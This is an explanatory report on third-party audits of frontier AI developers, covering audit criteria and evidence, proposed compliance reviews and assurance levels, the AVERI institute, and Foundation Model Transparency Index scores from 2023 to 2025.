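# Institutional transparency audits of AI developers: what they examine, who conducts them and what they have found

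## What is examined when an AI company is audited

An institutional audit of an AI developer examines the company's documents, decisions and practices against stated criteria and reports a verdict. It covers what a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has promised, who decides whether to release a new model, what records those people keep, and whether the company's public account matches what its staff did. Financial auditors have examined companies this way since the nineteenth century, but the practice is new for AI developers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed outside assessments of the leading developers in *Frontier AI Auditing* and, as of January 2026, knew of no established precedent for assessing a developer's risk culture or internal processes. In September 2026, Krywko still found no standard for what a rigorous audit involves, in *Can independent AI auditors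 keep up with frontier AI development?*

Demand for such audits comes largely from promises that outsiders cannot check. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks they will measure and what they will do when those risks rise. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) reports that twelve companies had one in May 2025, and that customers, governments and rival firms often cannot tell whether a company follows its framework. Some insiders, including directors and employees who work on other projects, cannot tell either.

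### Testing a model and auditing its maker

Most outside scrutiny of AI developers has focused on their models. An evaluator gives a model tasks, such as writing working code to break into a computer, and records how far it gets. The results help show what the model can do, but not who approved its release or on what evidence.

OpenAI's history shows why an audit needs to examine whether a company follows its own safety procedures. In December 2023 the company issued guidelines that allow its board to hold back a model its leadership has deemed safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). For the launch of GPT-4o the following spring, a Safety Advisory Group was to receive a scorecard of risks and advise the company's leaders, the Sun Journal reported. Insiders have disputed at least twice whether people followed the procedures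 in place at the time. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that in winter 2022 Altman, the chief executive, told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4; Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that it had approved only one. Mira Murati, formerly the chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for a new model to go before the company's deployment safety board, according to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*. Testing the models could not settle these disputes. An auditor would want the committee's minutes, the lawyers' advice and the messages between the people involved.

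*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes "narrow" audits from "broad" ones, which examine how the organisation governs its development work. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish three layers. The first is the model, the second is the systems around it (access controls, logging, incident response), and the third is governance, which covers who may make decisions, who can object and whether public disclosures are sound. They consider governance audits the cheapest and the slowest to go out of date, because a company changes its lines of authority less often than its models.

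Governance can look sound on paper while the technical controls fail. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and incident-handling policies in 2017 but left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them. An auditor can just as easily be right about the thing examined and wrong about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". For example, a flagship product may be well controlled while an internal research model with wider permissions is not. Or the public interface may have strong defences while the servers that store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, and the part most worth stealing) have weak ones. Institutional audits therefore use model tests as evidence about the company. Auditors can, for instance, rerun some of a developer's own evaluations to check whether its staff conducted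 them as described.

It is less certain how much of the real risk lies in governance. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) calls governance the primary failure mode in real incidents, arguing that systems discriminate because no process required anyone to check for fairness before launch. This judgement is based on audit experience and concerns AI systems in general rather than frontier companies specifically.

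### The four parts of an audit

The standard definition of an audit, from the International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018), is a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it to determine how far the organisation fulfils the audit criteria. An audit meant to inform the public must also be published, which the definition does not require.

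The criterion is the promise, standard or law against which the auditor judges conduct. It can be the company's own policy. The current edition of ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) lists an organisation's own policies alongside statutes and formal standards. Some policies are worded so loosely that no conduct could breach them. Anthropic's 2025 framework, for example, stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain final decisions. Homewood and colleagues would replace such clauses with if-then commitments, which name the condition that triggers the consultation. They also separate compliance (whether the company did what it promised) from adequacy (whether the promise was enough to control the risk).

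ISO defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the audit criteria and can be verified. Auditors have limited time, so they usually work from samples, and the choice of sample affects how much confidence readers should have in the result.

The auditor first compares the evidence with each criterion and records a finding of conformity or nonconformity, then draws an overall conclusion from all the findings. In an invented example from Gomez and colleagues, a company's incident logs keep too little of the conversation around each incident, and routine deletion has destroyed key data before investigators reached it. The auditor rates the problem as medium and recommends keeping flagged sessions longer, perhaps for 90 days, and the report names who is responsible for the fix. Sometimes the auditor can only report that the evidence does not allow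 a judgement. Under ISO's principles, auditors should also report any serious obstacles they met and any unresolved disagreements with the company.

What is published about an audit ranges from nothing, to a statement that it took place, to a summary or a detailed report. Technology companies commonly advertise a security certificate but show the audit report behind it only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. Homewood and colleagues note that this gives outsiders very little information. It also removes some of the pressure on the company to fix what the auditor found.

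### What the documents show

The table lists the main documents an auditor can ask for. Several checks in the last column follow Gomez and colleagues, who pair kinds of evidence with tests an auditor could run.

| Document | What it shows | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Which risks the developer measures, and what it promises to do at each level | Whether the framework ever halted or changed a decision |
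| Risk report | The developer's argument, with evidence, that the risk from its models is at a stated level | Whether the evidence supports the argument, and which steps rest on the company's word |
| Model card or system card | The tests, results and safeguards that the developer reports for a release | Whether the version that staff tested is the version on sale |
| Published principles for model behaviour | How the developer intends its models to act | Whether training and product decisions follow the principles |
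| Charter and bylaws | The company's purpose, and who can appoint, remove or overrule whom | Whether the people with formal authority were able to use it |
| Board minutes | What directors heard, questioned and decided | Whether a release went ahead over an unresolved safety concern |
| Release sign-offs (checklists, approval emails, tickets) | Who approved a release, when, and with what evidence in hand | Whether the approval followed the tests and came from the right person |
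| Incident log | What went wrong and how staff responded | Whether the response led to changes in models, controls or policy |

Developers write the first four for readers outside the company, though they may redact parts of a risk report. Board minutes, sign-offs and incident logs normally stay inside the company, and these records bear most directly on who approved a release. An auditor would compare several documents to establish this. The framework states the threshold and names the decision-maker, the model card contains the published test results, the sign-off gives a name and a date, and the minutes may record an objection that appears nowhere else.

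Winecoff and Bogen (2024) observe in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* that nobody can deduce the history of reviews and mitigations by inspecting a finished AI system, and that a company may find this history very hard to reconstruct if it did not write it down at the time. A missing decision record is therefore a finding in itself, but an ambiguous one, because the company may not have made the decision properly or may only have failed to take notes.

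If no record exists, or the company will not show it, the auditor may accept an attestation, which is a formal statement by the company that a fact is true. An attestation names the person who vouched for the fact, so that person can be identified if it proves false, but the auditor is still relying on the company's word.

### From public pages to staff interviews

Homewood and colleagues sort an auditor's sources into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as process manuals, internal reports and approval emails, can confirm that a control exists and help an auditor trace a particular event. Operational sources show daily work through staff interviews, attendance at meetings, or following a task from start to finish. Technical sources are the models and their supporting systems,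 including evaluation results, system logs, monitoring dashboards and, at the deepest level of access, the model weights. A reviewer who examines only structural sources can describe the formal lines of responsibility but may not discover that staff have stopped following them.

A source's tier is not a reliable guide to how secret it is. Anyone with an account can query a commercial model, which is a technical source, but few outsiders ever see board minutes, which belong to the structural tier.

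Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Even the deeper pilots they knew of at the start of 2026 offered only tests through a programming interface, some versions of models with fewer safeguards, some view of models' written reasoning, a limited set of internal documents, private attestations and a single staff interview. These provide little evidence of how an organisation makes decisions.

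More documents would not necessarily help auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. But employees may hold back in interviews for fear of retaliation or of breaching a confidentiality agreement, and they may have a financial stake in the launch under review. Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews, anonymous surveys and whistleblower protections, which should reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

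### Disclosure and verification

Brundage and colleagues use "transparency" to mean that a company discloses information to the public. Verification means establishing whether a specific claim is true. Either can occur without the other. A developer can publish a model card describing a careful release process that its staff skipped, which makes the claim easier to challenge but does not make it true. An auditor can confirm from confidential logs that a developer followed its release process and publish only that conclusion.

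Documentation is distinct from both disclosure and conduct. Winecoff and Bogen point out that a company may hold complete internal records and release none of them, and that what it does release may omit the most relevant details. A company's transparency score, high or low, is therefore weak evidence of its conduct. Disclosure still helps auditors by giving them claims to check, but verifying a claim achieves little if the company has said only that it thought about safety before launch. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own claims. They also want auditors to see unredacted documents, so that someone other than the company can judge whether a redaction was justified.

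### Kinds of assessment and kinds of assessor

Writers on the subject use "audit" loosely, and the looseness hides real differences in what an assessor has done.

An index scores several companies against one list of indicators and publishes the results. Universities and campaign groups produce most indexes, including the Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford, and the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation. The scorers use mostly public evidence, so they do not need a company's permission, but they can seldom examine anything the company has not chosen to release.

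A review usually examines one company in more depth, often at that company's invitation. Homewood and colleagues deliberately use "review" and reserve "compliance audit" for checks against legal obligations, such as the independent audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of certain online platforms. They note that audits tend to be more formal and to offer more assurance. Evaluation nonprofits such as METR, which is known for testing models for dangerous capabilities, have begun reviewing developers' risk reports.

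Certification measures every applicant against the same published standard. The standard for AI management is ISO/IEC 42001, and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* links certification under it to organisational controls such as AI policies and internal organisation. Specialist certification firms do this work, and accounting firms do similar work against other standards. An investigation examines a specific event to establish what happened. Companies often hire law firms to investigate because lawyers are experienced in interviewing witnesses and gathering evidence. In many jurisdictions, legal privilege also protects the findings, which helps a company speak freely to its lawyers but may leave everyone else with only a short summary.

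An audit in the strict sense has criteria set in advance, an auditor independent of the activity being examined, verifiable evidence and a documented finding on each criterion. Brundage and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include engagements that last a few weeks and rely heavily on the company's own statements. They concede that some other fields would not call these audits, and they propose graded assurance levels to mark the difference.

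None of the likely assessors has every skill the work needs. The four largest accounting firms audited every company in the S&P 500 in 2017 and know how to run a compliance review, but Homewood and colleagues rate their expertise in frontier AI as low. Homewood and colleagues rate evaluation organisations as high in AI expertise but low in compliance review, and suggest pairing the two. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute have had unusually deep access to unreleased models, and governments can use the law to enforce their requests. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire and keep enough specialists to do most of the auditing, and propose that governments set standards and supervise private auditors.

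ISO distinguishes first-party audits, by or for the organisation itself, from second-party audits, by customers and others with an interest in it, and third-party audits, by independent auditing organisations or government agencies. Third-party status does not guarantee independence, because the auditor can still depend on the company for fees or future access. Arthur Andersen was the third-party auditor of Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal in 2001. Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

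## Proposals for auditing safety promises with inside access

Two papers describe in detail how an auditor with inside access might check a developer's promises. Homewood and colleagues, writing in May 2025, propose that auditors check only whether a company follows its own safety framework. Brundage and colleagues, writing in January 2026, also want auditors to establish whether the company's other safety claims are true and whether its practices meet outside standards. Five people, including Homewood and Brundage, worked on both papers, so agreement between the two proposals carries less weight than it would if entirely different people had written them.

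### Reviewing a company against its own framework

A company commissions a third-party compliance review of its framework voluntarily. Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, had committed to such reviews by May 2025, but Homewood and colleagues knew of no practical guidance on how to conduct one.

Proponents expect reviews to make companies more compliant, though their evidence comes from other fields, where employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit and sometimes tell auditors about problems they have kept from senior managers. Rival developers could also benefit. Meta and OpenAI both defined acceptable risk in 2025 partly by what competitors had already released, which gives each company a reason to want proof that the others keep their promises. Directors would get a detailed report to act on, and bodies such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could get one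 too.

A company planning a review has six choices to make. Homewood and colleagues suggest three versions of each and allow companies to mix them.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the four largest accounting firms | An accounting firm with an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm with specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes and similar papers | Process documents and staff interviews as well | Daily communications, system logs and model tests as well |
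| Method | Grade the commitments as written | Turn key commitments into a short list of controls | Turn the commitments into a detailed list of controls |
| Disclosure | Announce that a review took place | Publish the overall result; give a summary privately to customers, industry bodies and governments | Publish the summary; give fuller results privately to the same groups |
| Response to failures | Delay nothing | Postpone some steps, such as a release, until the company complies in a few key areas | The same, with more key areas |
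| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The accounting firms appear in every version because Homewood and colleagues rate them highly on everything except AI expertise, including reputation and the handling of sensitive information. Specialist AI audit firms know more about AI, but they mostly check products built on frontier models, and their security tends to be weaker. Pairing firms complicates the contracts and leaves some doubt about who is responsible for a wrong conclusion.

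The simplest way to audit safety commitments is to grade each one directly, as pass or fail or by degree of compliance. This takes few resources and is easy for outsiders to follow, but two reviewers could read the same commitment differently. A second method translates commitments into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures that a reviewer can test. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, a company promises that its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) will stay accurate after release. The controls include two named staff members who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of threats and a check-in meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random set of controls for each objective and records any deviations.

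A third method grades how mature a process is on a five-level scale. If a company has promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous capabilities, at the lowest level it makes few forecasts or none. At the third level, the usual target, it makes them consistently and managers use them in decisions. Homewood and colleagues leave this method out of their suggested versions because a compliance review needs to define only the level that counts as compliant.

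A reviewer who sees only organisation charts and minutes cannot test most controls, and an AI evaluation firm would have little to contribute to such a review. In the minimalist version, an accounting firm with little knowledge of frontier AI reads high-level documents, and the company announces that a review happened but does not have to change anything. Homewood and colleagues consider the first two versions within reach for a leading developer's first review. Outsiders would learn almost nothing from the minimalist version, and a company free to choose the date could wait until its compliance looked good.

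Even the comprehensive version leaves a lot to the company's discretion. The company decides beforehand which areas are "key" and which actions it would delay, such as a public release or a training run. It may also decide which of the reviewer's findings to accept. Homewood and colleagues recognise that a company eager to release a model may make inadequate repairs, but their design gives nobody outside the company the power to reject those repairs.

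### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as third parties using "deep, secure access to non-public information" to rigorously verify developers' safety and security claims and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. The definition covers developers whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art, and focuses on those that keep their model weights private.

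The industry's own proposals are partly compatible with this. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that leading developers set up, describes "confirmatory" assessments, in which an outsider examines how a developer carried out its own assessments and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. The assessor may repeat some tests or review the methods. Brundage and colleagues also want such checks, but they want auditors to be able to choose their own measures and criteria, and to widen the inquiry when they find something unexpected. An auditor limited to the developer's chosen tests could confirm that staff ran them properly without considering whether they were the right tests.

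The audit covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and harms from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms. They found that the list covered every case except those that did little damage or involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars. They left out slow social changes, such as the loss of skills, because these are hard to trace to one company's actions.

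Auditors would examine models, computing hardware and governance, including parts of the company that customers never see. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Records of computing use can help reveal such a model, although a large unexplained amount might reflect poor bookkeeping rather than an undisclosed training run. Information security belongs in the audit because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without any of the safeguards on the public product. To judge how far to trust the other evidence, auditors also need to know how the company makes safety decisions, who writes the documents they are reading, and what incentives those writers have.

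### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL). The level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, whether the conclusion is favorable or unfavorable. For example, an auditor could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
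|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with some safety filters switched off; an organisation chart, a few internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
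| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to model internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that involves compromised monitoring or collusion among several parties |
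| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections; several independently chosen audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements at face value. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. AAL-3 auditors assume that their monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 is for readers who would not accept even those assumptions. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a safety agreement between the United States and China.

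The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is probably the most important for an institutional audit. An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could report that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. To reach that second conclusion, which is about the company's conduct, the auditor reads release checklists, escalation logs and decision records, then asks staff whether decisions really happen that way.

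Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that the second group could include, for example, any company that had produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. In January 2026 they counted a few recent assessments as AAL-1, including METR's review of an Anthropic risk report. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if large investments began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

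An audit's conclusion can also become outdated, for example if a company changes a safety filter the week after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each report to state the conditions on which its conclusions depend, and the certification to lapse or drop a level when those conditions change. Auditors would examine areas that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year, review events such as releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes daily.

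### AVERI

Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, announced the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) alongside the paper in January 2026. AVERI aims to stop AI companies from judging their own work, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described it as an action-oriented think tank that would run some pilot audits to show that the work is possible and leave others to expand it. AVERI does not intend to become a large audit firm. The announcement mentions work with companies on pilot projects but names no company and gives no dates.

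AVERI's most concrete contribution at its launch was helping to write AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. AVERI is a founding member of the forum, a group of assessment organisations. The standard covers who the evaluator is, what access the company gave, what limits it placed on publication, and whether there are conflicts of interest. It also bars payment that depends on the result. Brundage called it an early "bronze standard" and wanted a "gold standard" that would settle practical matters, such as when a company should show auditors its training process and whether the auditors should use company laptops. Another AVERI researcher, Sean McGregor, released BenchRisk, a tool for judging the quality of AI tests. An auditor could use it to vouch for the quality of a company's private tests without revealing them.

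AVERI has continued to argue for examining organisations instead of single models. In *Scaling Laws*, an April Lawfare interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed that argument and weaknesses in the California and New York AI laws.

The Decoder reported that the institute had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, who in Brundage's words "know where the bodies are buried". Brundage wrote that no donor supplied a majority of the money. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, has a commercial interest in audits becoming common because it works on insurance for AI risks and has proposed a standard that would consider whether a model has passed an audit. Five AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had also offered free use of their models. Because the institute promotes independent auditing, it will face questions about its own independence,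 though none of this shows that the design is wrong.

### Turning one promise into a test

Anthropic's 2025 clause on outside experts shows what an auditor would have to do in practice. Under the clause, the company "may" seek their advice before making final decisions on its capability and safeguards assessments, which cover how dangerous a model could be and whether the protections are sufficient.

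An auditor cannot test this clause as written, because "may" lets Anthropic comply whether or not it consults any experts. A hypothetical rewrite in the if-then form that Homewood and colleagues favour might require that, if a model scores above a stated level on the company's biological-weapons tests, at least one outside expert receive the full capability assessment and comment on it in writing before the responsible executive signs it.

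The auditor can now break the promise into facts and look for a record of each:

- a list of every model that staff tested during the period, including those for internal use only, with dated scores, to show when the duty arose;
- the expert's contract and disclosure of interests, to show that the person really was an outsider;
- the message that sent the assessment to the expert, with the attached version, to show that the expert saw the full document;
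- the expert's written comments, with their date;
- the signed final assessment, with the executive's name and the time of signing.

The auditor should also contact the expert. Homewood and colleagues class such outside inquiries as low-confidentiality evidence, and the expert's answer does not depend on how well the company keeps its files.

Suppose that one model scored above the trigger level, or may have done. The verdict would depend on what the auditor found.

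| What the auditor finds | Verdict under the rewritten promise |
|---|---|
| Written comments on the full assessment, dated a week before the signature | Compliant |
| Written comments dated a day after the signature | Noncompliant |
| Comments on a two-page summary, with no sign that the expert saw the full assessment | Noncompliant if the expert confirms this; otherwise undetermined |
| An executive who recalls written comments, but no copy | Undetermined, unless the expert can supply one |
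| No surviving test score | Undetermined, because nobody can show whether the duty arose |
| Comments that the company holds but will not show, without good reason | The auditor counts the refusal against the company |

Under the 2025 wording, every row would be compliant. The fourth and fifth rows show that even with a precise promise, a company could avoid a finding of noncompliance if it kept poor records, which seems the wrong incentive. One solution is to add record-keeping to the promise, so that losing a document becomes a breach. The last row follows Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

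The assurance level affects the verdict too. In the fourth row, an AAL-1 auditor might accept the executive's signed statement and report compliance. An AAL-2 auditor would want to see the document, or at least get matching accounts from the expert and the staff involved. If the company tested twelve models and the auditor examined four, the auditor should make no claim about the other eight in the report unless there is reason to think the four are representative.

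Compliance is also weak evidence that the consultation did any good. If the expert warned that the model was unsafe and the executive signed an hour later, a compliance reviewer would still pass the company, because it promised only to obtain comments. An auditor following the broader design would also ask whether the executive had answered the warning and whether accepted practice required more.

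Other promises are harder to make testable. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that it expected its concrete security measures "to evolve substantially". This is a forecast, so an auditor could test it only after the company said what evidence would prompt a change and who would make it. OpenAI's first framework described its risk thresholds as speculative and subject to refinement. An auditor would have to establish which version of the thresholds applied on the day of each decision, since a company could otherwise move a threshold after a model had crossed it.

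### Security, cost and the danger of box-ticking

Outsiders with access to a developer's secrets might leak or steal them. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe the breach of Capital One's cloud storage, which they attribute to an Amazon Web Services insider who had noticed the weakness during a compliance review. They recommend vetting reviewers, logging every file a reviewer opens, dividing sensitive material among several people and keeping the most sensitive documents in a monitored room. Banks and cloud providers already let private reviewers examine their security, and reviewers may find weaknesses before an attacker does. Homewood and colleagues conclude that the security benefits may outweigh the risks, but they do not measure either.

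The objection is strongest against the highest assurance levels, where auditors need the most sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues place some hope in software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models not in commercial use. Until such tools work on full-sized models, deep access will depend on trusted people and controlled rooms.

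Cost is a smaller obstacle for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. These figures exclude the time of managers, engineers and lawyers, which may matter more to a company in a hurry to release a model. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the reviewers and running an internal review first, but they accept that the cost may still be too high for a small company.

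A review also creates legal risk. If it shows that managers knew of a danger and did nothing, a court might later treat this as evidence of negligence. Brundage and colleagues emphasise, by contrast, that a good audit helps a company or its customers prove that they took reasonable care. Both outcomes are possible, so a company that expects bad findings has more reason to avoid a review.

Funding alone will not produce enough auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team to be able to audit them all. Brundage and colleagues propose training academic researchers and letting specialists work as subcontractors under a lead auditor. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they examine. They also want alternatives to the usual arrangement of companies paying their own auditors.

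Audits could also become box-ticking exercises. Homewood and colleagues expect this wherever commitments are too vague to rule anything out, and propose that reviewers list the commitments that need more precise wording. But more precise wording can make a promise easier to game. Under the rewritten clause above, a company could pass by choosing a sympathetic expert and allowing one afternoon for comments. Brundage and colleagues would keep an audit's goals fixed while letting auditors change their methods. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that has inspected the auditors of public companies since the Enron scandal. It could repeat an audit with the same access to see whether a second team reached the same conclusion, and withdraw the credentials of auditors who did poor work. It would need legal authority, which they expect to take time.

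The objection that Brundage and colleagues answer least completely is the lack of an agreed standard. They acknowledge that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. Existing regulations generally require companies to have safety policies but specify little about what the policies must contain. In the meantime, auditors can use a company's own commitments, industry practice and legal requirements. Relying on a company's own commitments gives an advantage to companies that promise little, because an auditor can find almost no breaches of a framework worded with "may" and "expect". Outside criteria would remove that advantage, but Brundage and colleagues leave them for companies, auditors, regulators and standards bodies to write.

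## The Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on how much they disclose about their flagship models and their own practices. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that can underlie many products, as OpenAI's models do for ChatGPT. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) hosts the index, and researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produced the latest edition. They ask every company the same 100 questions, so a company can't improve its result by promising less, as it could in a review against its own framework.

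The index has been published three times, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest in July 2026, and no newer edition appears to have come out by early December 2026. The current scores therefore describe the models that were the companies' flagships in May 2025.

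### How the researchers score a company

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts its 100 yes-or-no indicators into three areas. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release stages. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model, which uses the company forbids and how it reports incidents.

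Each indicator is worth one point, so a figure for the water used in training counts as much as a whistleblower protection policy. Most indicators concern the technology, but the 2025 edition added a few about the developer, including how it organises its staff and whether any group reviews a model before release.

In 2025, the researchers asked 23 developers to each submit a report answering every question. Companies had four weeks, or up to six with an extension. Seven submitted reports. The researchers wrote reports for six more themselves, using only what those companies had published, not press reports. They also had an AI agent search the same sources. On average, the agent found relevant information that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found on 8. People checked everything the agent found and decided every score. The result suggests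 that the 2023 edition, for which people did all the searching, may have missed some disclosures, although companies could point out errors then too.

Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 answers. They agreed on 89.4% and discussed the other 138 until they reached consensus. This is good agreement, but two scorers would often agree by chance. Companies averaged about 31 points at this stage, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree on about 57% of answers.

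Each company then saw its scores and had a week to send a first response, which often led to long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points, nearly a quarter of the average final score. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. This stage corrects real mistakes but favours companies with staff to spare, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on the effort a company makes.

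### One answer from OpenAI

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows how the scoring worked for o3, OpenAI's flagship model in May 2025. Indicator 98 covers whether the developer has an internal or external body that reviews core issues about a model before deployment. OpenAI answered that its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had reviewed the test results for o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, and determined that neither reached the "High" threshold in any of three risk categories. The scorers found a matching statement in the published system card, wrote "SAG as oversight mechanism suffices" and awarded the point.

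A company can meet the criterion by disclosing such a body and giving some description of its scope. OpenAI would also have earned the point by disclosing that it had none. The scorers did not need the group's minutes or evidence that it could stop a release, so a dispute like the one over whether Sam Altman misled colleagues about a safety review could not change this score.

Other criteria are stricter. Indicator 50 covers which outside organisations evaluated the model before release. OpenAI named the American and British government AI institutes, and its system card also listed METR and other private evaluators. OpenAI still scored zero because it had not disclosed the terms of the work or any payments. An auditor would need those facts to judge whether the evaluators were independent.

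OpenAI gave the same paragraph for indicator 51, on whom it had contracted to evaluate risks, and this time received the point. The criterion requires statistics on all contracted parties, but the scorers accepted the two government institutes. They had refused a point for nearly the same text on indicator 40, about special access to the model, because the two institutes might not be the full list. Even yes-or-no questions leave room for judgement, but outsiders can spot such inconsistencies because the researchers publish each answer with their reason for the score.

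That openness also matters because the researchers have ties to industry. The Stanford centres behind the index have partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer in 2025. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose these ties, and state that the partnerships did not affect the results and that the scores were final before Klyman's move.

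### Scores and silences

In 2023 the researchers scored 10 companies. The average was 37 points and the highest score was 54. In 2024 they scored 14 developers, and the average rose to 58 and the highest score to 85. The 13 companies in the 2025 edition averaged 40.69, which the researchers report as 40 in some places and 41 in others.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
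|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | IBM |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Writer |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 67 to 75 | 66 | AI21 Labs |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Index researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Google |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Amazon |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Index researchers |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Meta |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Index researchers |
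| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Index researchers |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Index researchers |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Index researchers |

The table covers the companies in the 2025 edition. AI21's 2024 score is a range because the researchers say only that it later fell by less than 10 points.

Nearly every company is silent about its training data. Five indicators cover the data's size, languages, subject matter and availability to outsiders, and eight of the 13 companies scored on none of them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by four of the researchers, names four topics on which the whole industry is opaque: training data, training compute (the computing power used to build a model), how people use the models, and the models' effect on society. Ten companies gave no key information about energy use, carbon emissions or water use. No company published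 detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model.

No company adequately disclosed train-test overlap either, which is how many of a test's questions also appeared in the model's training data. If some did, a high score may partly reflect memorization. Twelve companies published capability tests at release, and this omission makes their results harder to interpret. Only four published risk tests.

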